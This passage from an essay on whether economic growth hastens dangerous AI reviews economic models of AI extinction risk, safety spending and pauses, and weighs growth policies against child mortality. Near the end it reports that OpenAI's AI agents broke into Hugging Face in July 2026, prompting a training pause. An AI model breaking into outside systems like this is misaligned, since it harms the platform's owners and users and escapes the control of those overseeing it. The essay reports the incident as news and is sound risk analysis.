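where H is the total output of safety goods. If ε is less than β, a larger economy is safer even when the share it spends on safety stays fixed. If ε is moderately greater than β, risk can rise and then fall, and if it is much greater, catastrophe may be unavoidable. Both kinds of research follow Jones's equation with the same λ and the same φ, so with fixed shares of scientists, consumption technology and safety technology grow equally fast in the long run. If λ were half as large for safety research, safety technology would grow half as fast. A hazard rate that the draft expects to stay constant would then rise for ever, unless society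 kept moving more people into safety. By giving both fields the same exponent, the draft assumes away the difference that Yudkowsky's argument depends on.

The later paper has an example in which safety improves over time independently of technology. The hazard rate is A times x, and x falls as 1/(1 + t)². If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of surviving is about 14%. If A grows faster, as the 1.5th power of 1 + t, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of surviving is zero. This example is much closer to Yudkowsky's and Dai's worry than the rest of the paper is.

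Slower growth could also raise the hazard by more than it lowers it. By the earlier estimates, one percentage point less growth for a decade would slow progress towards AGI by only about 0.6% (using compute) or 1.7% (using spending). At ζ = 1.5, that lowers the hazard from AGI by about 0.3% or 0.8%. But AGI would then arrive in a society about 9% poorer than otherwise. If the planner has already begun to make sacrifices and the danger from AI doesn't depend on the rest of the economy, the planner's rule for x implies that this society accepts about 4% more hazard, with β = 2 and γ = 1.5.

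So the wealth effect could outweigh the speed effect even if governments responded only a fifth as strongly as the planner. If they don't respond to wealth at all, only the small speed effect remains, and it favours slower growth. The model doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, because it assumes that somebody is choosing x sensibly.

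## Models that weigh the benefits of AI against extinction

Yudkowsky asked whether faster growth makes a catastrophe more likely. Several economists and philosophers have asked instead how much risk the benefits of technology are worth, or how quickly people should adopt a technology that might be dangerous. Suppose faster growth raised the chance of extinction from 10% to 11% and made the survivors three times as rich. Yudkowsky would be right that growth adds to the risk, but an economist could still conclude that the growth was worth the risk. So a model's conclusion about whether to accept some risk neither confirms nor refutes Yudkowsky's argument.

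In most of these models, AI causes economic growth, whereas Yudkowsky argued that growth makes AI arrive sooner. The models are still relevant to his question because some of them imply that growth changes how cautious people should be about AI.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

Charles Jones, the economist behind the research equation with λ, presents the simplest of these models in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). An AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate g for each year it runs, but has a probability δ each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, T, to run it. Consumption rises to e^{gT} times its present level, and the chance of survival is e^{−δT}. For simplicity, the model assumes that all the growth and all the risk happen at once, and that survivors keep their new level of consumption for ever.

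Running the AI for one more year is worth it as long as

$$\delta \times v(c) \le g$$

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. As people get richer, v rises, which is the same wealth effect as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. They should turn the AI off once v reaches g/δ.

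Take Jones's case of 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, so that g/δ is 10. How long it takes v to rise from 6 to 10 depends on γ, which again sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ = 2, each doubling of consumption is worth half as much as the one before, and Jones's formula becomes v(c) = 7c − 1, with present consumption equal to 1. Then

$$7c-1=10, \qquad c = 1.57, \qquad T=\frac{\ln 1.57}{0.1}\approx 4.5 \text{ years}$$

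Society runs the AI for four and a half years, becomes 57% richer and accepts a 4% chance of extinction. If γ = 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same, and v rises only with the logarithm of consumption. In that case, society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5, which is below the starting v of 6, so society should never turn the AI on, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3.

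Jones made up the 1% and 2% risks to illustrate the trade-off. The useful result is that the answer depends heavily on γ, a parameter unrelated to AI.

### Longer lives and faster ordinary growth

In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk that society takes when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that society should accept in return for different benefits.

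| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 2, infinite consumption is hardly better than 10% growth, because there is an upper limit to how much consumption can improve a life. This limit doesn't apply to the benefit of living longer. If AI halved the death rate, people would live to 200 on average instead of 100, and a chance of living that long can outweigh a sizeable chance of dying early.

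Counting future people more heavily makes society more cautious if AI only makes people richer, because extinction would destroy more. It may not if AI also halves the death rate, because every future generation would benefit from the longer lives. In one of Jones's examples, which discounts the future very little, society should accept a 90% chance of extinction. Jones acknowledges that the model treats the death of 10% of people as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept much less risk.

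The second model also has a consequence for ordinary growth. For infinite consumption at γ = 2, with no change in the death rate, the highest acceptable risk is

$$\delta^* = \frac{1}{7}\times\frac{1}{1+g_0/0.02}$$

where g₀ is the growth rate without AI. At Yudkowsky's 1%, society should accept a risk of up to 9.5%, but at his 4% only up to 4.8%. People in the fast-growing world can expect to become rich without AI, so they gain less by gambling on it. Wealth has a similar effect in the first model. A society 9% poorer than ours, facing the same AI with γ = 2, would run it for about a year longer and accept a 5.3% chance of extinction instead of 4.4%.

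If real decisions followed this reasoning, growth would make the world more careful about AGI, but that is a large assumption. Carl Shulman's objection to the planner in Aschenbrenner's model applies here too, because companies competing to build AGI don't weigh the losses of everyone who might die.

Jones also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. The forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* extends his model with the option to pause. According to a correction from August 2025, the original code had missed the best solutions, and pausing is optimal in some cases.

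### How much to pay for safety

Jones later considered the cost of reducing the danger. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he described two worst cases. Somebody could use AI to make a weapon such as a supervirus, or the AI itself could wipe people out, perhaps without malice.

US policymakers value a life at about $10 million. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates that, at that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per person. If the danger is spread over 20 years, that justifies spending about 5% of GDP a year, provided the spending works well enough. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

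In most of the scenarios that Jones tried, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce existential risk from AI was worthwhile, even when he gave no weight to future generations. One percent is half the share of GDP that TS Lombard expected the United States to invest in AI in 2026.

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner also find that the world spends far too little on safety. In the 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, they consider a world where AI has taken over the main economic decisions, partly because people hand them over to save money. Economic growth could then approach the growth rate of computing hardware, which they put at 20–30% a year. They ask how much extinction risk a planner would accept for such growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk.

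A planner with a realistic dislike of risk spends a great deal to prevent even an unlikely extinction. If no amount of spending can remove the danger completely, the planner may prefer not to build AGI at all. This conclusion changes only if the value of consumption has no upper limit, and Jones's results also depend heavily on this assumption. Growiec and Prettner compare whole futures, though, so their argument doesn't depend on how fast the economy grew before AGI.

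### Waiting to learn whether a technology is harmful

A society that doesn't know whether AI is dangerous might also adopt it slowly while it finds out. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't go back.

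In their example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is of the disastrous kind. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each year without a disaster is therefore evidence that the technology is safe. After t quiet years, the probability that it is dangerous has fallen to

$$\frac{0.2\,e^{-0.05t}}{0.8+0.2\,e^{-0.05t}}$$

which is 8.4% after 20 years and 3.3% after 40. The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as the danger looks less likely.

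Faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. When the technology improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years, but at 3.8% it takes almost 60. The damage it could do grows with its power, and adopting it a year early brings only one extra year of benefits, while an irreversible mistake causes losses forever. With the future discounted at 4% a year, a loss that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6% is worth about $71 today. If it grows by 3.8%, it is worth $500. The 60-year figure is therefore sensitive to small changes in the growth rate or the discount rate, because the two are so close. If they were equal, adoption would never start. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster improvement justifies faster adoption instead.

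Faster growth of the *old* technology also delays adoption, because sectors gain less by switching and those that can't switch back lose more. Acemoglu and Lensman find that this holds for private firms too, although firms adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. This is another way ordinary growth could reduce the danger from AI, even without a wise planner. But it concerns the use of AI in ordinary business. The few companies trying to build AGI aren't likely to stop because other industries are doing well.

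Waiting helps in this model, as in Wei Dai's argument, because evidence arrives at a rate that doesn't depend on the economy. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that this rate also doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology. That is reasonable for misuse of existing AI systems, such as disinformation, which people may notice before the systems are everywhere. It fits AGI badly, because nobody could learn from a disaster that caused extinction, and a decade without disaster before AGI is built is little evidence of what would happen if somebody built it.

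### Faster science and engineered diseases

Matt Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, quantifies a similar trade-off for biology in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023). He compares the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. The pause leaves people poorer and less healthy, but it also delays by a year what he calls the "time of perils", which begins when terrorists can engineer new viruses.

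Clancy took his estimates of the danger from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. About half were specialists in the relevant risks, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They debated one another and revised their answers. Clancy converted their forecasts into an increase in the yearly death rate that starts when the time of perils begins.

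| | Extra deaths per year, as a share of the population | Yearly chance of extinction | Value of the long-term future above which a pause is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 1 in 625,000 | 19,000–91,000 years |
| Specialists | 0.0385% | 1 in 4,375 | 95–472 years |

If extinction is impossible, the benefits of science outweigh the danger as long as the extra deaths stay below 0.13–0.15% of the population a year, depending on how the model treats health. The higher figure equals an attack that kills 1% of humanity every six and a half years. Even the specialists' forecast is well below that rate.

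The case against pausing science is much less clear once extinction is included. Clancy measures the value of the long-term future in years of the present wellbeing of everyone alive. The expected loss from one extra year of danger is roughly that value times the yearly chance of extinction, which the specialists' forecast puts at 1 in 4,375. With this forecast and the more realistic model of health, pausing and continuing are equally good if the future is worth 95 years. A year of science is therefore worth about 95/4,375 of a year, or eight days, of the world's present wellbeing. Someone who agrees with the specialists and thinks the future is worth thousands of years should prefer the pause. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

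He leaves out the danger from AI because companies drive AI progress, largely outside academic science. But he does consider the possibility that AI will protect people from engineered diseases. If AI is coming anyway, faster progress in biology could bring those diseases before the protection. This argument has the same form as Yudkowsky's, except that AI is the protective technology.

Clancy also considers the case where it is too late to delay the danger, for example because the necessary discoveries have already been published. In that case, science has only benefits. Similarly, if economic growth hardly changes when AGI arrives, its other effects matter more.

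### When progress brings the end closer

The value of faster progress depends heavily on whether it also brings forward humanity's end, a question that Toby Ord's Forethought paper raises. Suppose quality of life starts at 10 and rises by 1 each year for 100 years, so the last year is worth 109. If all progress comes a year earlier, the first year is worth 11 instead of 10. If humanity still ends on the same date, the last year is worth 110, and the total rises by 100. If the end also comes a year earlier, the years run from 11 to 109, and the total falls by 10, because people lose a year at the present quality of life and gain nothing in return.

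In this example the possible gain is ten times the possible loss, so advancing progress is a good bet unless the chance that the end moves too is above 91%. More generally, if quality of life at the end would be m times what it is now, the threshold is

$$1-\frac{1}{m}$$

This calculation supports progress less strongly than it appears to, because it treats the end as certain and only moves it by a year. Yudkowsky thought faster growth would make an early end more likely. The 100 years in the example are worth 5,950 in total, so raising the chance of extinction at the start by 1 percentage point would reduce the expected value by about 60, six times the value of the lost year.

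Ord thinks economists have missed the problem partly because their models usually have no end date. In such models, bringing progress forward always seems to add a better year later on. Many models also discount the future, which makes it attractive to reach the good years sooner even if there are fewer of them. Ord finds it troubling to defend progress on the ground that society is impatient.

### Counting only the people alive today

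In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die without a drastic advance in medicine. Suppose a person would live 40 more years without superintelligence and 400 more if it went well. Building it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills them is below 90%.

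Delay is harmful on this view because people die while they wait. If 1% of people die each year, and superintelligence has an 80% chance of going well, a year's delay has to raise that chance by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. The 22-day delay from a decade of slower growth would have to raise it by only about 0.05 points. If future generations count too, the deaths during the delay matter far less, and a much smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify it.

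In many of Bostrom's models, developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, Bostrom explained that he had set aside the question of what minimises existential risk. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

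A brief pause just before deployment puts the delay in the period when researchers can study the finished system, while slower economic growth spreads the same delay over decades.

### A model with a race in it

None of these models includes a race between capability work and safety work. The one that comes closest is by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes a laboratory that divides its compute, K, among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability F and safety knowledge S grow as

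$$\dot{F} = r(F)\,(xK)^{0.5}, \qquad \dot{S} = \sigma\left(0.5+0.5\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}\right)$$

Here x is the share of compute that goes to capability research and s is the share that goes to safety research. The factor r(F) rises as AI gets better at AI research, and σ is the productivity of safety research. Gan measures safety knowledge, S, by how much it reduces danger, so adding ln 2 to S halves the hazard of every later system.

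If the shares stay fixed, four times as much compute doubles the speed of capability research but doesn't speed up safety research, because the exponent on compute is 0.5 for capability and 0 for safety. This is the most extreme form of Yudkowsky's compute argument. Gan assumes the difference in exponents and doesn't test it.

Gan's main scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says they aren't estimates.

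His equations can be used to calculate the effect of slower growth, though he doesn't do this himself. In the scenario, compute doubles every six months. If it doubled every 12 months instead, with everything else the same, the period would last 22.5 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 71%. Halving the growth rate of compute lowers the risk by only 4 percentage points, even though the model is favourable to Yudkowsky's premise. This is because half the danger is state risk, which has longer to build up when progress is slower. If all the danger were transition risk, the chance of catastrophe would be about 64%. Cutting economic growth by one percentage point, which slows the growth of compute by less than 1%, would lower the risk by well under a tenth of a percentage point.

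A pause has a much larger effect. If the laboratory stops capability research for the first 12 months and uses that compute for safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 15%. Compute also quadruples during that year, so the laboratory can afterwards follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. Fast growth in compute is therefore harmful in this model if nobody pauses, but it makes a pause more useful.

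### What a full model would need

The table checks each model for the four features that Yudkowsky's argument requires.

| Model | Separate capability and safety research | Different parallelisation exponents | Compute as an input to research | General growth distinct from AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft | Yes | No, both the same | No | No |
| Jones on the AI dilemma | No | No | No | Partly, as growth without AI |
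| Jones on safety spending | Safety spending only | No | No | No |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | No | No | No | Yes, as growth of the old technology |
| Clancy | No | No | No | Partly, as science that doesn't affect AI |
| Forethought (Ord) | No | No | No | No |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Safety spending only | No | No, but it drives growth after AGI | Partly, as futures without AGI |
| Bostrom | Safety progress only | No | No | No |
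| Gan | Yes | For compute, not for workers | Yes | No |

None of these models has all four, and no other published model seems to. Gan's comes nearest, but compute in it grows at a fixed rate whatever happens to the economy. Jones's model and Acemoglu and Lensman's both separate ordinary growth from AI, but they leave out Yudkowsky's main concern, that ordinary growth speeds up AI research.

The inequality from the discussion of compute can already represent all four features. It needs five numbers for each field: λ, β, and the responses of workforce, speed and compute to economic growth (a, b and d). A modeller would have to estimate all ten just to find out whether growth helps or hurts safety relative to capability. The modeller would also have to specify how much faster than the economy AI investment grows, how much each unit of safety work reduces the danger, and whether governments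 become more careful as their countries get richer, in order to work out growth's effect on the chance of catastrophe.

Economists could estimate some of these quantities now. Records of hiring and chip purchases show how AI companies respond when the economy speeds up or slows down, and experiments with different numbers of AI agents could measure λ on tasks that a computer can score. The productivity of safety research is much harder to estimate. Gan's unit, the number of times that research halves the danger, is the right one, but nobody has measured safety research in it. Researchers can count how often a model fails a test, but they don't know how many failures correspond to a given chance of catastrophe. Until they do, a modeller can choose plausible exponents for safety research that make growth look either harmful or helpful.

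## What the arguments imply for growth policy

Nobody sets the growth rate directly. Governments and donors choose policies such as faster building permits or larger research grants, and two policies that add the same amount to GDP can affect AI very differently. Suppose a new permitting law gives AI developers 10% more compute than they would otherwise have. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, AGI arrives earlier by

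$$\frac{\ln 1.1}{\ln 5} = 0.059 \text{ years}$$

or about 22 days. A decade of economic growth one percentage point faster has the same effect. So anyone who takes Yudkowsky's argument seriously needs to know what a policy speeds up, and its effect on GDP is a poor guide to that.

The sizes in this table are illustrations, based on the growth rates used in the earlier estimates of delay.

| Policy | Main channel | Possible effect on AI |
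|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for data centres and power | Compute | 10% more compute brings AGI forward by 22 days |
| Chip subsidies | Compute, after several years | 5% more AI chips brings AGI forward by 19 days |
| Chip export controls | A rival's compute, and cooperation | Halving a rival's compute sets it back by 5–9 months |
| Funding for science | Number and speed of researchers, mostly outside AI | Small for AI, possibly larger for engineered diseases |
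| Skilled immigration | Number of researchers | Depends on how many of them do safety work |
| Housing reform | General output | 1% more US output brings AGI forward by 2 days |
| Growth in the poorest countries | Almost none | 10% more output brings AGI forward by less than 5 hours |

### Data centres and chips

The 22-day figure for permits assumes that permits and electricity are what limit data centres. If companies are short of chips instead, faster permits achieve much less. Even so, this policy affects capability work more directly than any other in the table, so on Yudkowsky's premise about compute it is the most worrying. A government could keep most of the economic benefit by speeding up permits for homes, power lines and ordinary factories while attaching safety or security conditions to the largest data centres.

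Chip subsidies take longer to have an effect because a new factory takes several years to start production. They may also add little to the world's chip supply if they mainly move production from one country to another.

Export controls slow one country. If they halve a rival's compute, the rival falls behind by about five months at the rate training compute is growing, or nine months at the rate chip sales are growing. AGI doesn't arrive any later if the leading developers are elsewhere. The controls widen the leading country's lead, which reduces risk only if that country uses some of the lead for safety. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, counted controls on chips and chip-making equipment among arguable examples of concrete progress on worst-case AI risks. But the controls may also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate, and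 they give the other country a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

### Science, immigration and housing

Companies already spend enormous sums on AI, and much of the gain from public research comes in other fields. Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen lead the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, they cite an estimate by the economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers that each dollar spent on research and development returns about $14 to society.

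Berger and Oehlsen's main worry about funding science is that faster research in biology could make engineered pandemics more likely. According to the forecasts in Matt Clancy's report, the benefits of science outweigh this danger if extinction is left out, but Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team thinks the forecasts badly underestimate the danger. Coefficient Giving therefore devotes about 20% of its grant money for "metascience", the study of how to fund and conduct science better, to work that also helps biosecurity. Berger and Oehlsen believe this makes the grants good for biosecurity overall. That requires each dollar in the 20% to reduce the risk, on average, by more than four times as much as each of the other dollars increases it.

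Yudkowsky's argument gives less reason to worry about reforms that save scientists time than about grants to hire more scientists. Coefficient Giving's *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025) criticises the main American science agencies for excessive paperwork and slow grant reviews. Reducing the paperwork and speeding up the reviews lets each researcher work faster, which helps serial and parallel work alike.

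Skilled immigration raises the number of researchers, which is the form of growth that Yudkowsky had most reason to worry about. With exponents of 1 for capability work and 0.5 for safety work, the safety workforce must grow by 2% to keep pace with a 1% rise in the capability workforce. But the safety field is so small that 2% of it was only about 22 people in 2025. A visa programme that let a few dozen people start safety careers could therefore offset a much larger number of capability researchers. People who already do safety work abroad wouldn't add to the safety workforce by moving, though the move might make them more productive.

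Immigration also affects which country leads in AI. Berger and Oehlsen support immigration research and advocacy partly so that the United States and other productive democracies can attract the best AI talent. In the comments on Daniel's *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* (2021), the blogger Applied Divinity Studies suggested recruiting scientists from China in particular, as a policy that both supporters of faster progress and people worried about existential risk could accept. This helps most if the receiving country is more careful with AI than the country the scientists leave. If neither country is careful, it mainly gives one competitor more researchers.

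Housing reform affects AI much less directly. Coefficient Giving has supported groups that campaign for more homes, including one that helped pass New York's "City of Yes" zoning reform. The city's planning department expects the reform to add 80,000 homes over 15 years. Cheaper housing lets people move to more productive places, and some of them will work on AI. But AI companies can already pay enough to cover San Francisco rents, so cheaper housing may matter more to someone choosing a job at a safety non-profit. Builders of homes and data centres also compete for some of the same workers. I expect all these effects to be small compared with the benefit to tenants.

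### Growth in poor countries

John Halstead and Hauke Hillebrandt argued that effective altruists should do more to promote growth in poor countries. Halstead later considered whether this might increase existential risk. He thought the concern deserved careful attention but found it hard to see how development in low- and middle-income countries could affect AI risk. He treated China's growth as a special case.

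A rough calculation supports him for the poorest countries. Countries the World Bank classifies as low-income produce well under 1% of world output, so raising their output by 10% adds less than 0.1% to the world's. Even if AI developers received their full share of the increase, AGI would come less than five hours earlier. The calculation is less reassuring for a large middle-income country such as India, which trains many engineers and has a substantial technology industry.

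Halstead thought growth in poorer countries would probably reduce the risk from pandemics, since richer countries have better health systems and the most advanced biology happens elsewhere. Growth would worsen climate change but also let poor countries pay for flood defences, desalination and better farming. It makes countries more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, but he thought the existential danger from nuclear war came mainly from the United States and Russia, and that today's poorer countries were very unlikely ever to own thousands of warheads.

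He nevertheless disagreed with the economist Tyler Cowen that raising growth is the best thing to do for the long-term future. He thought the better reason to raise growth was its effect on people who already exist. In 2013, a much more pessimistic commenter on Yudkowsky's post had reached a similar conclusion. The commenter argued that growth in the poorest countries adds almost nothing to dangerous research, so it lets more people live good lives before the world possibly ends.

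### What slower growth costs

The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Over ten years, an income of $3 a day rises to $4.03 if it grows at 3% a year, but only to $3.66 if it grows at 2%.

Lower incomes also lead to more deaths. In *Wealthier is Healthier* (1996), Lant Pritchett and Larry Summers compared incomes and death rates across developing countries over several decades. They estimated that a 10% rise in income reduces infant and child mortality by roughly 2–4% in the long run. They calculated that weak growth in the 1980s caused more than half a million child deaths in 1990 alone.

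The United Nations estimates that 4.8 million children under five died in 2023. If growth were one percentage point slower everywhere for a decade, incomes would end up about 9% lower, which implies roughly 95,000–190,000 extra child deaths a year by the end of it. Over the whole decade, there would be half a million to a million extra deaths, among people who have nothing to do with AI. This total is rough because child mortality is falling anyway and income takes time to have its full effect.

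In return, AGI would arrive about 22 days later. Half a million to a million deaths is 0.006–0.013% of the world's population. Counting only these deaths and the people alive today, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.006–0.013 percentage points to offset the deaths, or 0.1–0.2 points per year of delay. Many people who fear AGI think another year would lower the risk by more than that, so on their assumptions the deaths don't refute the case for slower growth. But the deaths do make it important to find a less harmful way to get the same 22-day delay.

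Over the decade, the world would also lose income equal to about half a year's output, well over $50 trillion in total.

### Speeding up progress, including AI

Members of the progress studies movement, which studies what causes scientific and economic progress and how to get more of it, think slow growth is the greater danger. In Daniel's summary, they believe the Industrial Revolution was the best thing that ever happened to humanity and fear that its benefits may be running out. Peter Thiel, the technology investor, told an effective altruism conference in 2013 that continued stagnation in the rich world would lead to apocalypse, whereas innovation offers a chance of survival.

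Jason Crawford, who founded the movement's best-known organisation, Roots of Progress, made a more cautious case in reply to another commenter on Daniel's post. He wasn't convinced that slowing down reduces even existential risks, and thought that more knowledge, technology, infrastructure and wealth might be the best protection. He agreed that moral and social progress had fallen dangerously far behind material progress, but didn't know what anyone could do about it.

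How much the growth rate matters also depends on how long civilisation lasts. Cowen has guessed, half-jokingly, that it has 600–800 years left. Daniel points out that over 500 years, 3% growth gives about 21 doublings and 2% gives 14, so the faster-growing economy ends up more than a hundred times larger. If civilisation instead lasts for millions of years, physical limits will end exponential growth early, and a slightly better chance of surviving is worth far more than getting rich a little sooner. People who agree about how growth affects AI risk can therefore still disagree about whether to promote growth.

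Matthew Barnett makes the most direct case against delay in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026). He supports faster AI because he expects it to bring medical progress and prosperity to billions of people alive today. He co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

Barnett doesn't think anyone can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, given that housing experts can't agree about the next twenty years. He also argues that an asteroid could end intelligent life on Earth, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive and might build their own civilisation. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement and judges how bad it would be mainly by the eight billion deaths. Readers who think AI systems couldn't be conscious, or who care specifically about humanity's future,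 will reject this argument.

He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. He says nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die during the longer delay. That figure is too high, since about 62 million people die each year from all causes. But the corrected total, about 620 million over ten years, is still far more than the 80 million or so expected deaths that a one-point reduction in risk would prevent.

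Much depends on whether delay makes AI safer, and Barnett doubts that it does. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them, found the faults and fixed them, and he expects the same of AI. One reader replied that society adapts more easily when a technology changes gradually, so Barnett's own account could support a slower pace. The comparison with aircraft also doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would survive to learn from it.

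Barnett's position supports faster permits and more chips more strongly than it supports growth in general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result covers only a speed-up of all technology together, so it does not in general support a policy that mainly speeds up AI.

### How Coefficient Giving defends doing both

Coefficient Giving is a useful test case because it funds both economic growth and AI safety. In March 2025 it launched the Abundance and Growth Fund, with at least $120 million to spend over three years on housing, science and related policies. It did not mention AI risk in the announcement. Later that year, Berger and Oehlsen published their fuller defence of funding both progress and safety.

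They argue that safety is a kind of progress, and that neglecting it can stop a technology. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused a public backlash, and American regulators did not approve construction of a new reactor again until 2012, although nuclear power is one of the safest sources of energy. Safety work can also make a technology more useful, as it has with self-driving cars.

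They acknowledge that the two aims sometimes conflict. They think AI companies have ample reason to improve capabilities but too little to invest in safety, because the company pays for it but everyone benefits. Most of their AI grants therefore go to reducing the worst risks, while some fund uses of AI that markets neglect, such as designing vaccines. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), Berger said that safety organisations such as Redwood Research clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy.

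This is a good reason to fund safety, but Yudkowsky would object that the growth grants still speed up capability work, even if none goes to an AI company. The better answer is that the effect is tiny. At a return of $14.40 per dollar, the fund's $120 million would produce about $1.7 billion. Even if it all arrived in one year, it would raise world output by less than 0.002% and bring AGI forward by about five minutes. If the grants were a hundred times as productive, as successful campaigns for new laws might be, AGI would come about eight and a half hours earlier.

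Energy may be an exception, because data centres need power. Successful permitting reform could have a far larger effect on AI than the one calculated from GDP. The announcement says the fund may support such reform for energy and infrastructure, and Berger and Oehlsen criticise an American environmental law for delaying even clean power projects. They already use biosecurity grants to offset risks from their science funding, and they could treat energy and AI in a similar way.

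### Slowing AI instead of the economy

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, instead of changing the overall pace. Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. Common examples of protective technologies are vaccines, better cyber defences and AI safety research.

The arguments favour leaving economic growth alone and expanding safety work. By the earlier estimate, if growth is one percentage point faster for a decade, safety researchers will do about 2% less work before AGI. To make up for this, the field would need about 2% more researchers if safety work can be divided perfectly among them, or 2.5% more if the parallelisation exponent is 0.5. That is 23 to 28 people on top of the 1,100 working in 2025, and the number would rise as the field grows. At $300,000 each, they would cost $7–8 million in the first year.

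This solution fails if safety work is completely serial, because adding people then doesn't help. It also becomes harder if growth makes a much larger difference to AI. In the earlier example, the world growing at 4% would need about 80% more safety researchers throughout to match the 83 units of safety work done at 1%.

Another difficulty is that protective and dangerous technologies often depend on the same knowledge. Berger and Oehlsen quote the scientist Michael Nielsen's point that quantum mechanics led to modern semiconductors and molecular biology as well as nuclear weapons. Barnett thinks AI has the same problem, since people fear general-purpose agents for the same abilities that would make them so useful. He expects these agents to bring larger benefits than specialised medical AI, because medical progress also needs new industries to make and deliver treatments. For example, more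 medical research in 1925 wouldn't have produced MRI scanners without plants that could liquefy helium on a large scale.

If adding safety researchers isn't enough, governments and companies can slow capability work directly. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, so stopping all of it for 22 days would leave about $60 billion unspent. Slower growth produces the same delay at a cost of more than $50 trillion, over 800 times as much. The comparison doesn't depend on the benefits of AI, because both delays postpone them equally. The $60 billion excludes lost customers, idle data centres and the cost of enforcing a halt, but these would have to total about $50 trillion to make the halt as expensive as slower growth.

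In 2013, a commenter asked Yudkowsky how to reduce the resources for unfriendly AI without reducing growth. He agreed that cutting resources for AI specifically would work, but noted that much of the research took place in financial firms and at Google. He also imagined a competent government running a secret safety project with thousands of researchers, which might let more of the work proceed in parallel without helping anyone build unsafe AI. He usually regarded such a project as politically impossible.

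Slowing AI development directly became a practical question in 2026. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says that it paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks that summer and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Two weeks is nearly two-thirds of the delay to AGI from a decade of slower growth, but a pause at one company delays AGI by that much only if its competitors stop too.

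Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed wider measures in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first measure on its own and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it. Neither promise commits a company to a slower pace. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat, and President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. By early October 2026, companies had shown that they could pause their own work, but there was still no enforceable agreement to slow the whole industry.

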